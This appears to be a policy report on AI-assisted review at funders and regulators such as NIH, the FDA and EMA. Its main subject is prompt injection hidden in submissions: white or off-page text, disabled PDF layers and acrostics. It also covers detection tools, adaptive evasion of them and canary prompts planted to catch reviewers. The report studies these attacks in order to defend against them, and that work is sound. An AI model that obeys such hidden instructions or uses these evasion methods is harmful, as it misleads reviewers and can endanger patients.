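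Some of the benefit of AI may depend on taking extra time. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial by Goh's group, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*. Athni warns that verifying and correcting Elsa's errors could likewise make some FDA reviews slower than before.

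## Technical defences against manipulated submissions

Reviewers miss many of a model's errors, so agencies also need ways to stop manipulated text before it reaches the model or to limit the damage when it gets through. Researchers have tested most of these defences on conference papers, CVs and artificial files. None of the detection tests described here used drug applications, study protocols or grant proposals.

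### Restricted formats and cleaned copies

The simplest defence is to accept less formatting. If a funder collects answers through a plain-text web form, white or tiny type becomes ordinary type that a reviewer can see. The form can also reject zero-width spaces and other invisible characters. It can't stop an instruction written in plain view, and it can't accept figures, equations or complicated tables. Such a form suits short grant proposals and the questionnaire part of an ethics application much better than a drug study report.

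An agency that has to accept PDFs can canonicalise them, which means converting each file to one plain, standard form and removing whatever a person could not see before a model reads it. Software can delete comments, metadata, hidden layers and old revisions, but it will miss text hidden anywhere it does not check. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that a common extraction program ignores text in a PDF layer that the author has switched off, or beyond the outer boundary of the page, while ChatGPT can still read it. An agency that checks a file with one program and then gives the original to a different one can therefore miss an instruction, so it is safer to give the model only the cleaned copy.

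The agency can also turn every page into a picture and extract the words by optical character recognition (OCR), in which software identifies letters by their shapes. This defeats most hiding methods, including altered fonts, because the software reads what the page displays. Very faint type can still get through: Murray's OCR program could read letters a shade off white on a white page, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas first. OCR also makes mistakes, and a misplaced decimal point in a dose or a liver test could do more harm than the hidden instruction OCR was meant to remove. Regulators would do better to take numbers from the structured data files when they have them.

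### Comparing the extracted text with the visible page

Cleaning removes hidden text, but an agency may also want to know that an applicant put it there. Murray's program, PhantomLint, looks for it in four steps:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and compares each block with ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". A small language model measures similarity of meaning, so the wording need not match exactly.
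2. If a block looks suspicious, the program makes a picture of the part of the page where that block should appear.
3. It runs OCR on the picture and lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the picture.
4. It raises an alarm only if the missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

Both conditions are needed to keep false alarms down, because either can occur without manipulation. A paper about prompt injection may quote many such instructions in plain view, and OCR misreads a few words in almost any long document.

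PhantomLint caught the hidden instruction in all 26 test files that Murray built, which covered nine families of hiding methods. It also caught at least part of the instruction in all 113 real documents known to contain one, mostly CVs and preprints. It raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. Murray also ran it on the 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It wrongly flagged three, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

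Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for typical phrases, so the sample favours the wordings that PhantomLint looks for, which makes its perfect detection rate less impressive. An instruction to describe a drug's safety as unremarkable may or may not be close enough to "do not highlight negatives", which is on the list, for the program to detect it. The conference's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them by then, or the program may have missed them.

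The program took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one laptop would need about four weeks to scan the 35,000 applications that NIH had under review in September 2026, and 30 laptops would need about a day. Longer files would take more time. The same false-alarm rate would produce about 32 false alarms, and a person could resolve each one by looking at the page. The program runs locally, so an agency could use it without sending confidential applications to an outside company.

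Gharami and colleagues combined a similar comparison with simple rules for spotting instructions. They correctly classified all ten clean papers and all ten manipulated ones, but they had written the hidden instructions themselves, and 20 papers are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Screening for instruction-like text

Many general defences look only at the extracted text and try to recognise an instruction by its wording. Extraction discards the formatting, such as white type, that is the best evidence of hidden text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) compared detectors on 2,919 artificial one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 25% of the manipulated files. A detector that combined the text with the PDF's structure, such as the position, size and colour of the type, caught 971 of 973.

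The combined detector also raised 78 false alarms on the 1,946 harmless files, a rate of 4%. If one application in a thousand contained a hidden instruction, that rate would give about 40 false alarms for every manipulated application. But the published accuracy figures imply that nearly all the false alarms came from harmless files the researchers had matched to the manipulated ones as a harder test, rather than from the plain originals. An agency's false alarm rate would therefore depend on how many of its harmless files have unusual features. Scanned documents often do, because the software that makes a scan searchable may put a layer of invisible text behind the image.

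The detector was weak against some hiding methods that the researchers had left out of its training. When the instruction was spelled out in an acrostic, the detector scored the manipulated file higher than its harmless match in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, and they do not expect their results to hold for arbitrary real PDFs.

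Some agencies may prefer to screen the text with a second language model. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, a small screening model can miss an instruction disguised as a puzzle or role play that the larger model behind it will decode and follow. A screening model as capable as the main one makes every request slower and more expensive. Asking the reviewing model itself to check the text is cheap but unreliable. When Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether papers contained hidden text, it found between 3% and 19% of the hidden instructions, depending on their type.

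Defences also tend to perform worse than their published results when attackers study them. Gharami and colleagues describe an experiment by Nasr and others on 12 well-known defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although some of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Applicants usually can't practise on an agency's private system, so 90% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But they can practise on a public tool such as PhantomLint, which is open source, and revise a draft until the tool no longer flags it.

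A scanner for hidden text cannot detect visible persuasion. The program that Yang and colleagues used to revise papers raised the papers' scores without adding any instruction, so comparing the extracted text with the visible text would find nothing. In the heart drug case, a report that devotes two pages to headaches and leaves the liver tests in an unexplained table would also pass every check described so far. Someone has to compare the summary with the data to find the problem.

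### Separating instructions from data

Any text that gets past the scanners goes into the prompt, where labels and training make a model less likely to follow instructions in the applicant's text. Enclosing that text in labelled tags takes very little effort. But an applicant can forge a label, as researchers did with GPT-4o, so the software should also remove anything in the document that looks like one.

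Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that such measures can ever solve the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the centre, David C explains that programmers can completely prevent attacks that slip commands into a database. Language models, however, have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so developers try to impose one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way and warns buyers about products that promise to stop it. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

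This argument rests on how language models currently work, so it might not apply to a future design. For now, the results with adaptive attackers support it. David C advises working out how much harm a successful injection could do, and considering doing without a language model where that harm would be unacceptable. By that standard, using a model to summarise a protocol for an ethics committee member who will read it anyway is easier to defend than using one to sort studies into an exempt category that no member will see.

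### Limiting what an agent may do

An agent can turn a misleading instruction into an action, such as opening other files or sending a message. David C recommends ordinary software limits that hold whatever the model writes. Under one simple rule, a model reading a document would have no more privileges than the document's author. An FDA agent working on a company's application could then read that application but not a competitor's, and it could not send a letter or change a record without a person's approval.

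CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced similar guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The announcement lists risks including privilege escalation, in which a system gains access it should not have, and gaps in accountability. The guidance, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish, tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

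These limits protect other files and systems, but they do little to protect the summary, because a model needs no special access to leave nine patients out of a paragraph. Strict limits would also make the FDA's merged data less useful, because a reviewer may want to compare a new implant with earlier devices from other makers. The agency could let a model search other companies' files in a separate session that never contains the new applicant's text, and then leave the comparison to the reviewer.

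### Repeated runs

A reviewer can ask for the same summary several times, with small changes to the prompt or the document, and look for disagreements. The idea is that a hidden instruction often works only in a particular context, so small changes may break it, while a normal request should keep giving similar answers. Gharami and colleagues included this check in their design but did not report results for it. They cite JailGuard, a system by Zhang and others that used this method to detect attacks on text models with up to about 86% accuracy. JailGuard needed many queries for each input, and 86% accuracy would mean too many false alarms for an agency that receives mostly honest files.

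Repeated runs work best against unreliable attacks. Suppose the hidden line in the heart drug report works in 80% of runs, and the reviewer requests five summaries. If the runs are independent, the chance that all five omit the nine patients is about one in three. If the line works in 99% of runs, that chance is about 95%, and the agreement between the summaries will look like confirmation.

Using models from different companies should help more against hidden instructions than against persuasive prose. The tests on conference papers found large differences in how readily models follow hidden instructions, but models tend to be alike in favouring persuasive prose. The agency pays for every extra run, and someone has to find out which answer is right when the runs disagree. Scores for grant proposals can vary a good deal between runs even when nobody has tampered with the file, so many disagreements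 will be random variation.

### A signed record of the evaluation

None of these defences lets an applicant or an auditor verify what the agency did with a file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a preprint from April 2026, proposes a system for grant funders that would allow this verification while keeping the model and the scoring guide secret.

When a proposal arrives, the agency computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file. Software then makes a cleaned copy that contains only the visible text and section headings, and computes a second hash from it. If the software kept strictly to text and headings, it would also drop the figures, which would be a serious loss in many proposals.

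During cleaning, the software looks for phrases such as "assign maximum score", invisible characters, and sentences in the file's metadata that read like instructions. It records what it finds in a log kept with the evaluation. An auditor can then see what the agency removed, and the panel learns that an applicant may have tried to influence the model.

The cleaned copy goes to a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot look inside. Before any evaluation, in a step called remote attestation, the processor measures the software loaded there, including the model, the scoring guide and the prompt template, and signs the result. An independent verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved versions that the agency committed to in advance.

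The model then scores the proposal, gives reasons and flags points it is uncertain about. The protected environment signs the output together with the hashes, the measurement and a timestamp, and the agency adds this record to a tamper-evident log. The human panel receives the record and the original proposal, makes the decision and notes where it disagrees with the model.

| Part of the record | What an auditor can check |
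|---|---|
| Hash of the original file | The agency started from the file that the applicant sent |
| Hash of the cleaned copy | Repeating the cleaning gives the same text |
| Signed measurement of the software | The approved model, scoring guide and prompt were in use |
| Hash and signature of the output | Nobody changed the evaluation afterwards |
| Timestamp | The evaluation existed before the applicant complained |

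Attestation shows which process ran, but according to the preprint it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". If the cleaning misses a hidden instruction, the system will produce a valid signature on a manipulated score. Scores based on a biased scoring guide would also get a valid signature, as long as the agency had approved the guide.

The cleaning and the first log are outside the protected environment, so the auditor still has to trust that part of the agency's system or repeat the work. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list of approved versions, and the preprint recommends that an independent body keep it instead. The design also depends on the processor maker's signing keys and isolation being sound.

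The preprint reports no prototype or test. Cloud companies already sell the system's central component, a protected environment for language models, but the complete system is only a proposal. The preprint predicts that it will run more slowly than ordinary software and advises agencies to measure the slowdown. A small ethics committee could get much of the benefit from a simpler record containing the original file, the cleaned text, the prompt, the model version and the output. Readers would have to trust the committee not to alter this record.

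### Prompts planted to catch reviewers

Editors have themselves used hidden text to detect reviewers who use a model where the rules forbid it. They add a hidden instruction to the copy sent for review, directing any model to include a certain phrase, and later search the reviews for that phrase. A funder could do the same, since Rao and colleagues got a model to insert such phrases in most of its reviews of 52 real grant proposals.

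The largest published case is ICML 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. Of these people, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted their own papers, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers. It also deleted the flagged reviews, so some papers needed new reviewers.

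The method makes false accusations very unlikely if the editor chooses the phrase at random from a long list. A reviewer may happen to use some phrase on the list, but is unlikely to use the one hidden in that particular paper. To bound the chance of wrongly flagging anyone at all, count every appearance of a listed phrase in all the human-written reviews and divide by the length of the list:

chance of at least one false accusation ≤ appearances of listed phrases ÷ number of phrases on the list

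Rao and colleagues tested the risk of false accusations on 10,022 conference reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Citations from their list of 109,989 invented ones appeared about 320 times in those reviews, so the chance of even one false accusation was at most about 0.3%. With a list of 1,000 technical terms, the average review contained between four and five of the terms, and simply flagging every review that contained its assigned term would have falsely accused about 46 people. ICML required two phrases from a list of about 170,000 and had a person inspect every match. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation in the whole conference at one in 10,000.

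The method misses far more people than it wrongly accuses. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could easily get around it, and that it mainly catches those who upload the PDF and paste the answer into their review. Among reviewers who were barred from using a model and answered the later survey, more than a fifth admitted using one. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which detects AI-written text from its style. It classified only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban as written by a human. Such programs make mistakes, and often label a person's own review as AI-written after a model has polished it, so their results are weak evidence against any individual reviewer.

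Whether the penalty is fair is harder to settle. Co-authors who had broken no rule lost their papers because of one person's review. Reviewers who reworded the output escaped detection, so only the careless were caught. Agarwal and colleagues also stress that a flag shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point, not that the review was bad. However, the reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban, and nobody who strongly preferred the policy permitting some AI use had been assigned to the stricter one.

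Prompts that organisers hide in submissions to catch AI-written reviews can also harm an innocent applicant. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the NeurIPS conference, initially rejected a paper, believing its authors had planted a hidden prompt. Auer converts some PDFs to Word files, which can make hidden text visible. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who did not ask might never have learned that the authors were not responsible.

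The markers at NeurIPS reportedly included ordinary phrases such as "The claims of the paper", and one reviewer found the same prompt in all four assigned papers. If the organisers used the same phrases in every paper, the guarantee that depends on choosing phrases at random would not apply. They declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

Planted prompts also conflict with the other defences. Cleaning a file removes the planted prompt, and a model that resists hidden instructions from applicants will also ignore those from editors. Some reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey called the method obsolete for that reason. Others proposed that conferences provide a vetted model and log its use. A funder that did this could clean every file before the model read it, which it cannot do when a reviewer uploads the original to a public chatbot.

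## Rules that regulators, ethics bodies and funders have adopted

Research funders in the United States, Britain, Europe and Australia forbid reviewers from uploading applications to public chatbots. They usually give confidentiality as the reason, and some add that judging a proposal is the reviewer's own job. Few of the published rules mention applicants who try to manipulate a model. The clearest exception is the European Medicines Agency's 2024 warning that documents may contain hidden text.

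NIH and NSF bar reviewers from nearly all use of language models on applications. The ERC and several national funders let reviewers use them to help with wording. ARPA-H and the drug regulators run models themselves under stated conditions.

### Bans on reviewers' use

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) forbids reviewers from using language models to analyse an application or write a critique of it. Before a review meeting, reviewers sign an agreement not to put any content or original idea from an application into an online AI tool. Members of NIH's advisory councils sign a similar agreement. Reviewers who need such technology for accessibility can get an exception, but must tell the official in charge beforehand.

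NIH imposed the ban because nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores text, or who will see it later. The ban is broader than this reason requires, because it also covers a reviewer who analyses an application with a model on an offline laptop, which would leak nothing. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May.

NSF's rule leaves more room for change. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) bars reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to "non-approved" AI tools. NSF treats anything uploaded this way outside its firewall as public, and warns that it might become training data. Reviewers count as special government employees, so they are subject to the same disclosure laws as NSF staff.

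NSF had approved no AI tools for reviewers when it issued the notice, according to *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023), so the rule worked as a ban. But NSF can relax it by approving a tool, without rewriting the policy. A spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *National Science Foundation is looking to approve more uses of generative AI* said NSF would list approved uses in its public inventory. According to the University of California, San Francisco, NSF has since postponed the next edition of its proposal guide, where it might have updated its AI rules, while the White House budget office revises government-wide grant rules.

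These bans give some protection against manipulation, although neither agency adopted its ban for that purpose. White text on a white page has no effect on a human reader. But a reviewer who breaks the ban will probably give a public chatbot the original file, with any hidden text still in it, and has a reason to conceal doing so, so nobody else will check the output. The vetted and logged tool that some ICML reviewers proposed would be safer than secret chatbot use, though not necessarily safer than a ban that reviewers obeyed.

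### Help with wording and background searches

The ERC guidelines of March 2026 are based on confidentiality and on what the ERC calls non-delegation, which means that reviewers must understand and judge a proposal themselves. Using a local model addresses only confidentiality. Reviewers therefore may not use even a local model to summarize a proposal in place of reading it, to assess its methods or novelty, or to write a first draft that they edit into a review.

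The European Research Council (ERC) allows reviewers to use a model to translate or polish a review, or to search for information on the topic. They may also have a secure model expand their bullet points into paragraphs if it adds no judgements, though the ERC would rather receive the bullet points. Reviewers may use a university's internal AI system only if contracts bar the provider from storing the text or training on it and prevent unauthorised access, and the rule against delegation still applies.

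The ERC also forbids reviewers to ask a model whether a review is missing important points, because deciding what is important is part of the evaluation. The rule has a drawback, since AI feedback improved many reviews in the ICLR 2025 experiment, but it also removes a way for applicants to influence a review through the feedback.

UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets assessors use generative AI only to refine the language of a review, and bars them from putting any application text in the prompt. UKRI values assessors for their own expertise and judgement, and it also cites confidentiality.

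The Australian Research Council (ARC) has replaced its ban with a similar policy. Since 28 April 2026, it has let assessors in new funding rounds use AI to improve the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of assessments they have drafted. Australia's main funder of medical research updated its policy to match at the same time. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, the policy of a large British research charity, also allows "side tasks" such as checking whether someone has already done the proposed research.

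Using a model to polish a review is fairly safe because the model never receives the applicant's file. Background searches could still expose it to manipulation. If a reviewer asks a chatbot with web access whether a project is new, the chatbot might open the applicant's own preprint. An instruction there to praise the work, like those in the 18 papers found in July 2025, could influence the answer even though nobody uploaded the proposal. This risk is inferred from how search tools work, and the funders' policies do not discuss it.

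The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign researchers to Germany, gives reviewers more freedom. Its *The use of generative AI* (2025) lets them use AI as an aid if the tool will not use information from the application for anything else, especially training. Reviewers must personally check every output that contributes to their assessment and remain fully responsible for it.

The foundation sees little risk that an applicant could use AI to deceive it. It funds people rather than projects, so it gives equal weight to an applicant's career and earlier work, and it asks the proposed host how the application came about. A proposal tuned to sway a model would therefore affect only part of the evidence. The foundation also relied on tests in which AI could not write a convincing proposal on its own. That finding is probably out of date, since human reviewers in the 2026 test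 on physics proposals rated AI-written and human-written ones about equally.

### Funders that use models themselves

ARPA-H says it uses AI summaries because it expects strong interest in IGoR and the research is urgent. It also wants to help the government learn to use AI responsibly at scale. Its safeguards are that experts make the decisions and applicants know about the model. Disclosure lets honest applicants object or ask questions, but dishonest applicants also learn that there is a model that could act on a hidden instruction. An agency that discloses its use of a model therefore has more need to remove hidden instructions from the files.

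Seven British organisations, including UKRI, Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* in June 2026. They forbid reviewers to enter applications into generative AI tools, but allow themselves to "process" applications with business versions of these tools they have assessed for security. They say they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions.

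The statement does not define processing. Wellcome gives the example of checking whether an application is eligible or within a scheme's remit, and rules out using AI to assess quality. But an application that fails such a check may never be assessed for quality. In the Indian screening study, a model that judged whether proposals fitted a programme's themes excluded more than half of those that a committee had sent to experts. Unless a person reviews the exclusions, a mistake about remit can therefore be as serious as one about quality.

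The promise about funding decisions also covers only generative AI, which the group defines as AI that creates new content. La Caixa's models only classify proposals, so a British funder could probably introduce similar triage without contradicting the statement. It would still need what the group calls human oversight of the final decisions.

### Conditions on staff use at drug regulators

The FDA says its tools remove tedious work and speed up reviews. It has offered three assurances about them, but none fully addresses the risk of manipulation.

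In December 2025 the FDA described its agent tools as entirely optional. A reviewer who distrusts them can therefore avoid them, but two companies' applications for similar drugs may be reviewed differently if only one of the reviewers chooses to use the tools.

The agency also says that its models are not trained on anything companies submit. This protects trade secrets and prevents text in an application from permanently changing the model. It does not prevent indirect prompt injection, which works without training the model.

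The third assurance, as the FDA worded it in May 2026, is that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, this would require reviewers to check every passage that Elsa retrieved from the merged data, which would use up much of the time saved. The agency more likely means that reviewers remain responsible for the result. It has not explained what a reviewer must do before an output counts as verified.

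Elsa runs in a cloud environment that meets the strictest level of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Such security controls mainly guard against intruders and leaks. They may not catch white text in a study report, because the FDA asked for the file and an authorised company sent it through the usual channel. Neither announcement mentions manipulated submissions, but the FDA may have internal security rules that cover them and good reasons to keep the details private.

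EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* advises staff at medicines regulators to take care when copying text into a prompt, because hidden text in a document can change the model's behaviour and harm the organisation. EMA published the principles in August 2024, almost a year before the hidden prompts on arXiv became news, and still presents them on its *Artificial intelligence* page.

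The advice works best for users who copy and paste text into a plain chat box, where white type usually becomes visible and they can notice it when they reread the prompt. Users who upload the whole PDF can't spot it this way. EMA also tells staff to make sure they trust the source of any raw data. For a drug assessor, that source is often the company seeking approval, whose data the assessor is supposed to check rather than simply trust.

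Other recommendations would help against both accidental errors and manipulation. Staff should check outputs more closely when an error could do more harm, have the model quote exact sentences, and report seriously wrong outputs to the appropriate team. EMA's example of such an output is a summary that turns criticism into support, which is also what a manipulative applicant would want. Such reports could alert an agency to a planted instruction whose effect an assessor had mistaken for an ordinary error.

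EMA also suggests asking the model to confirm its own answer. That is weak protection against hidden text, judging by the test in which GPT-4o missed most of the hidden instructions it was asked to find. EMA proposes that agencies consider tools to screen prompts for personal or confidential information. The same tools could also compare a file's extracted text with its visible page, though EMA does not suggest this. Each agency decides how far to adopt EMA's recommendations.

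### Federal rules on high-impact AI, and ethics committees

US agencies must also follow government-wide rules on AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, with extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and allowed waivers.

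Whether a review tool falls under these requirements depends largely on what "principal basis" means. A drug approval plainly affects safety, but an agency could argue that it bases the decision on the reviewers' own analyses and that a summary only helps them navigate the file. That argument is weaker if the reviewer reads little besides the summary, and weakest if a model removes applications before anyone reads them. Even where the requirements apply, the agency's test would cover manipulation only if it included files with planted instructions and misleading emphasis.

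The general US regulations for ethics committees specify who must attend and vote, and they require written procedures for reviewing studies. They do not set rules for how members use language models. A committee can add its own rule to those procedures, so practice may differ between institutions.

The funders' reasons apply well to ethics review. Protocols often contain a company's confidential plans, which a committee member should not paste into a public chatbot. The ERC's rule on delegation also suits ethics committees, because their members meet to form their own view of the risks. A committee that lets members use a model could require them to read the protocol and consent form first, since both are short enough for this to be practical. EMA's warning about hidden text also applies, because the investigator wrote both documents.

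### Rules for applicants

Funders disagree more about AI in applications than about AI in reviews. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* describes a July 2025 policy under which NIH will no longer consider applications that AI has substantially developed, in whole or in any section. NIH does not regard these as the applicant's original ideas. It still accepts limited help, such as reducing administrative work. Wellcome allows AI help with hypotheses, data analysis and abstracts, but requires applicants to disclose it. UKRI expects applicants to be open about such uses and tells assessors not to speculate about them. NSF only encourages disclosure, and the Humboldt Foundation does not ask for it.

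These rules concern who wrote the text, not whether it is manipulative. An applicant can type a hidden instruction by hand, and a proposal written entirely by AI may not try to mislead anyone.

Rules on research misconduct come closer to covering such manipulation. In May 2026 NIH and the health department's Office of Research Integrity listed AI-related conduct that could count as misconduct, including passing off AI-generated data as real and knowingly citing invented references. The British funders likewise forbid fabricated results, faked citations and misrepresented information, which a model reviewing an application might miss. But neither their rules nor the federal definition of misconduct clearly covers a hidden instruction telling a model to praise the project. A funder could fix this with one sentence forbidding any text meant to steer an automated reader, much as most machine-learning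 conferences already forbid hidden prompts. The Office of Research Integrity could do so in the AI guidance it is preparing, for which it has invited suggestions.

NIH's policy of July 2025 also limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, counting new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions together. Both parts of the policy took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline. NIH had noticed that some investigators were submitting far more applications than usual, possibly with the help of AI, and argued that this was unfair and strained the review system.

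The limit affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 13 out of 1,000 applicants submit ten each and the others average 1.5, the total is about 1,610, and a limit of six removes 52 of them, or 3%. The numbers other than the 1.3% are invented, but they show why a cap can stop extreme cases and barely change the total. A year after the limit took effect, NIH was preparing for a record number of applications, though the number might have been even higher without the limit.

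Funders very rarely limit how many applications one person may send, according to a review of funding practices that Salmon cites. They more often restrict resubmissions or the number of applications from each institution. UKRI plans to use such demand management more actively when it expects many applications. Institutional limits move part of the selection to universities, which may have less experience of it. If a university used a model to choose which proposals to put forward, applicants could try to manipulate that model too, and the university's rules might be weaker than the funder's.

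### How the policies compare

The last column of the table describes public policies and announcements. A body may have internal safeguards that it does not publish.

| Body | What it allows | Stated safeguard | Manipulation by applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | Reviewers may polish wording and search for background | Reviewers must understand and judge the proposal themselves | Not in the March 2026 guidelines |
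| NIH | No AI for analysing applications or writing critiques, with exceptions for accessibility | Signed confidentiality agreement | Not in the 2023 notice; later misconduct examples cover invented data and references |
| NSF | Reviewers may upload proposals only to approved tools | Confidentiality pledge | Not in the 2023 notice, apart from general misconduct rules |
| UKRI | Assessors may refine wording | No application text in the tool; penalties for misconduct | Covers false information, not hidden instructions |
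| Research Funders Policy Group | Funders may process applications | Security-assessed tools; human oversight of decisions | Covers false information, not hidden instructions |
| Wellcome | Reviewers may do side tasks; staff may check eligibility and remit | No AI assessment of quality | Covers false information, not hidden instructions |
| ARC | Assessors may correct the language and formatting of their drafts | AI limited to drafted assessments | Not in the April 2026 announcement |
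| Humboldt Foundation | Reviewers may use AI as an aid | Confidentiality; reviewers check all output | Considers deception with AI-written text, not hidden instructions |
| ARPA-H | The agency may organise and summarise submissions | Disclosure; experts evaluate and decide | Not in the IGoR statement |
| FDA | Staff may use Elsa and agents | Human verification; no training on submissions | Not in the two announcements |
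| EMA | Staff may use models suited to the data and the risk | Checking outputs and reporting errors | Warns about hidden text |

### Whether people follow the rules

Australia's first ban came after the Australian Research Council learned of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written, according to Library Learning Space (2023). So some reviewers were probably using chatbots before the council had an explicit rule about them, but we can't tell from this episode how many.

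Under the council's current policy, assessors must disclose their AI use when asked, and the council may remove an assessment if it suspects improper use, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. Such suspicions will often be hard to confirm because the council now lets assessors polish their reviews with AI, and a detector may flag a polished review as AI-written even if no model judged the application.

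The best measurements of rule-breaking come from the review of scientific papers. At ICML 2026, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted using one. If NIH's reviewers broke their ban at the same rate, independently of each other, just over half of applications would have at least one such reviewer among the three who write critiques. At a 5% rate, about 14% would. NIH's reviewers may be more careful than conference reviewers because they sign an agreement with a federal agency. Some of the ICML reviewers may also have used a model only for wording, so the share of reviews open to manipulation could be smaller than these figures.

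NIH's rule against AI-written applications is even harder to police. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity and take enforcement action at the same time, according to the University of Rochester. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires principal investigators to certify compliance before the university submits an application. Certification makes it harder for investigators to plead ignorance later, but it does not show whether AI wrote the text. The Humboldt Foundation decided not to try to detect AI-written applications because no reliable software existed and any new program would soon be out of date.

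The British cybersecurity call shows how a funder's rules can fail to cover decisions that another organisation makes about its money. Times Higher Education reported the AI triage in CRANE's UKRI-funded call three months after UKRI and the other British funders had revised their joint statement. CRANE did not sign that statement, and the statement's promise about funding decisions covers only the funders, so CRANE may not have broken any commitment. A funder could close this gap by requiring any organisation that distributes its money to follow its rules on AI.

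UKRI also plans to add in-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards from October 2026, according to its September announcement. This check does not depend on reviewers following a rule about language models. UKRI's policy forbids applicants to use generative AI during interviews. An interview could expose an applicant who cannot explain the proposal or defend its weak points, but a panel can interview only applicants who passed the earlier screening.

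## Who answers for a decision a model helped to make

CRANE, a British cybersecurity network, used AI triage that removed half the applications to a 2026 funding call. The resulting dispute is a rare public case of applicants contesting a model's part in a decision. No public evidence suggests that any applicant tried to manipulate the tool, but a rejected applicant who suspected a rival of doing so would have the same difficulty finding out what the model did and finding someone obliged to explain it.

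### What CRANE told its applicants

Oxford's computer science department leads the CRANE research network with £6 million from EPSRC, one of UKRI's research councils, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June 2026 the network offered about £580,000 for pilot projects and would contribute up to £50,000 to each.

CRANE told applicants in the call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. It did not warn that a tool might reject a proposal before anyone had read it. The document also described a college of reviewers and a panel that would consider applications after review, so applicants could reasonably expect a person to read each one. The document included an e-mail address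 for questions but no procedure for appeals.

On 25 September Times Higher Education reported academics' dismay that half the proposals had been eliminated without human review. Some of the criticism fell on UKRI, although CRANE had run the call. By 5 October, the magazine reported, CRANE had promised to repeat the review for every application.

CRANE could fairly point out that it had disclosed the possible use of AI. It could also argue that people still made the final ranking, but that is a weak defence of the first cut, because the panel ranked only the proposals that survived it. If a model wrote a review, nobody is accountable for that review.

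The seriousness of the fault depends partly on what the tool judged. In *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, Almeida (2026) separates formal eligibility, such as deadlines and missing forms, from merit, with a grey zone of interpretation between them. AI is best suited to the formal checks. A tool that rejected CRANE proposals for exceeding the word limit would have applied a rule anyone could verify, whereas rejecting them for lack of novelty, one of the call's criteria, would have meant taking over the reviewers' job.

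Repeating the whole review is fairer than rereading only the rejected half, because reviewers who know that a tool has rejected a proposal may start out against it. But the repeat comes late, since a nine-month project had to start in October 2026, the month of the promise, to finish by June 2027 as CRANE wanted.

CRANE's *Call for SIG proposals* (2026), a separate call for special interest groups, committed the network to having at least three members of its advisory board review each proposal. The September document may have had nothing to do with the dispute. But applicants can hold a funder to a promise like that, whereas the June wording gave them little to enforce.

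### Applicant, reviewer, institution and supplier

Suppose the FDA approves the heart drug after a reviewer relies on the summary that left out nine patients, and someone who takes the drug then suffers liver failure. At least four parties contributed to the mistake, and each had a different chance to prevent it.

| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Its own liver data and who prepared the file | Scan the final PDF for hidden text and discuss the liver results openly |
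| Reviewer | That a model wrote the summary and that a safety file should cover the liver | Open the safety tables |
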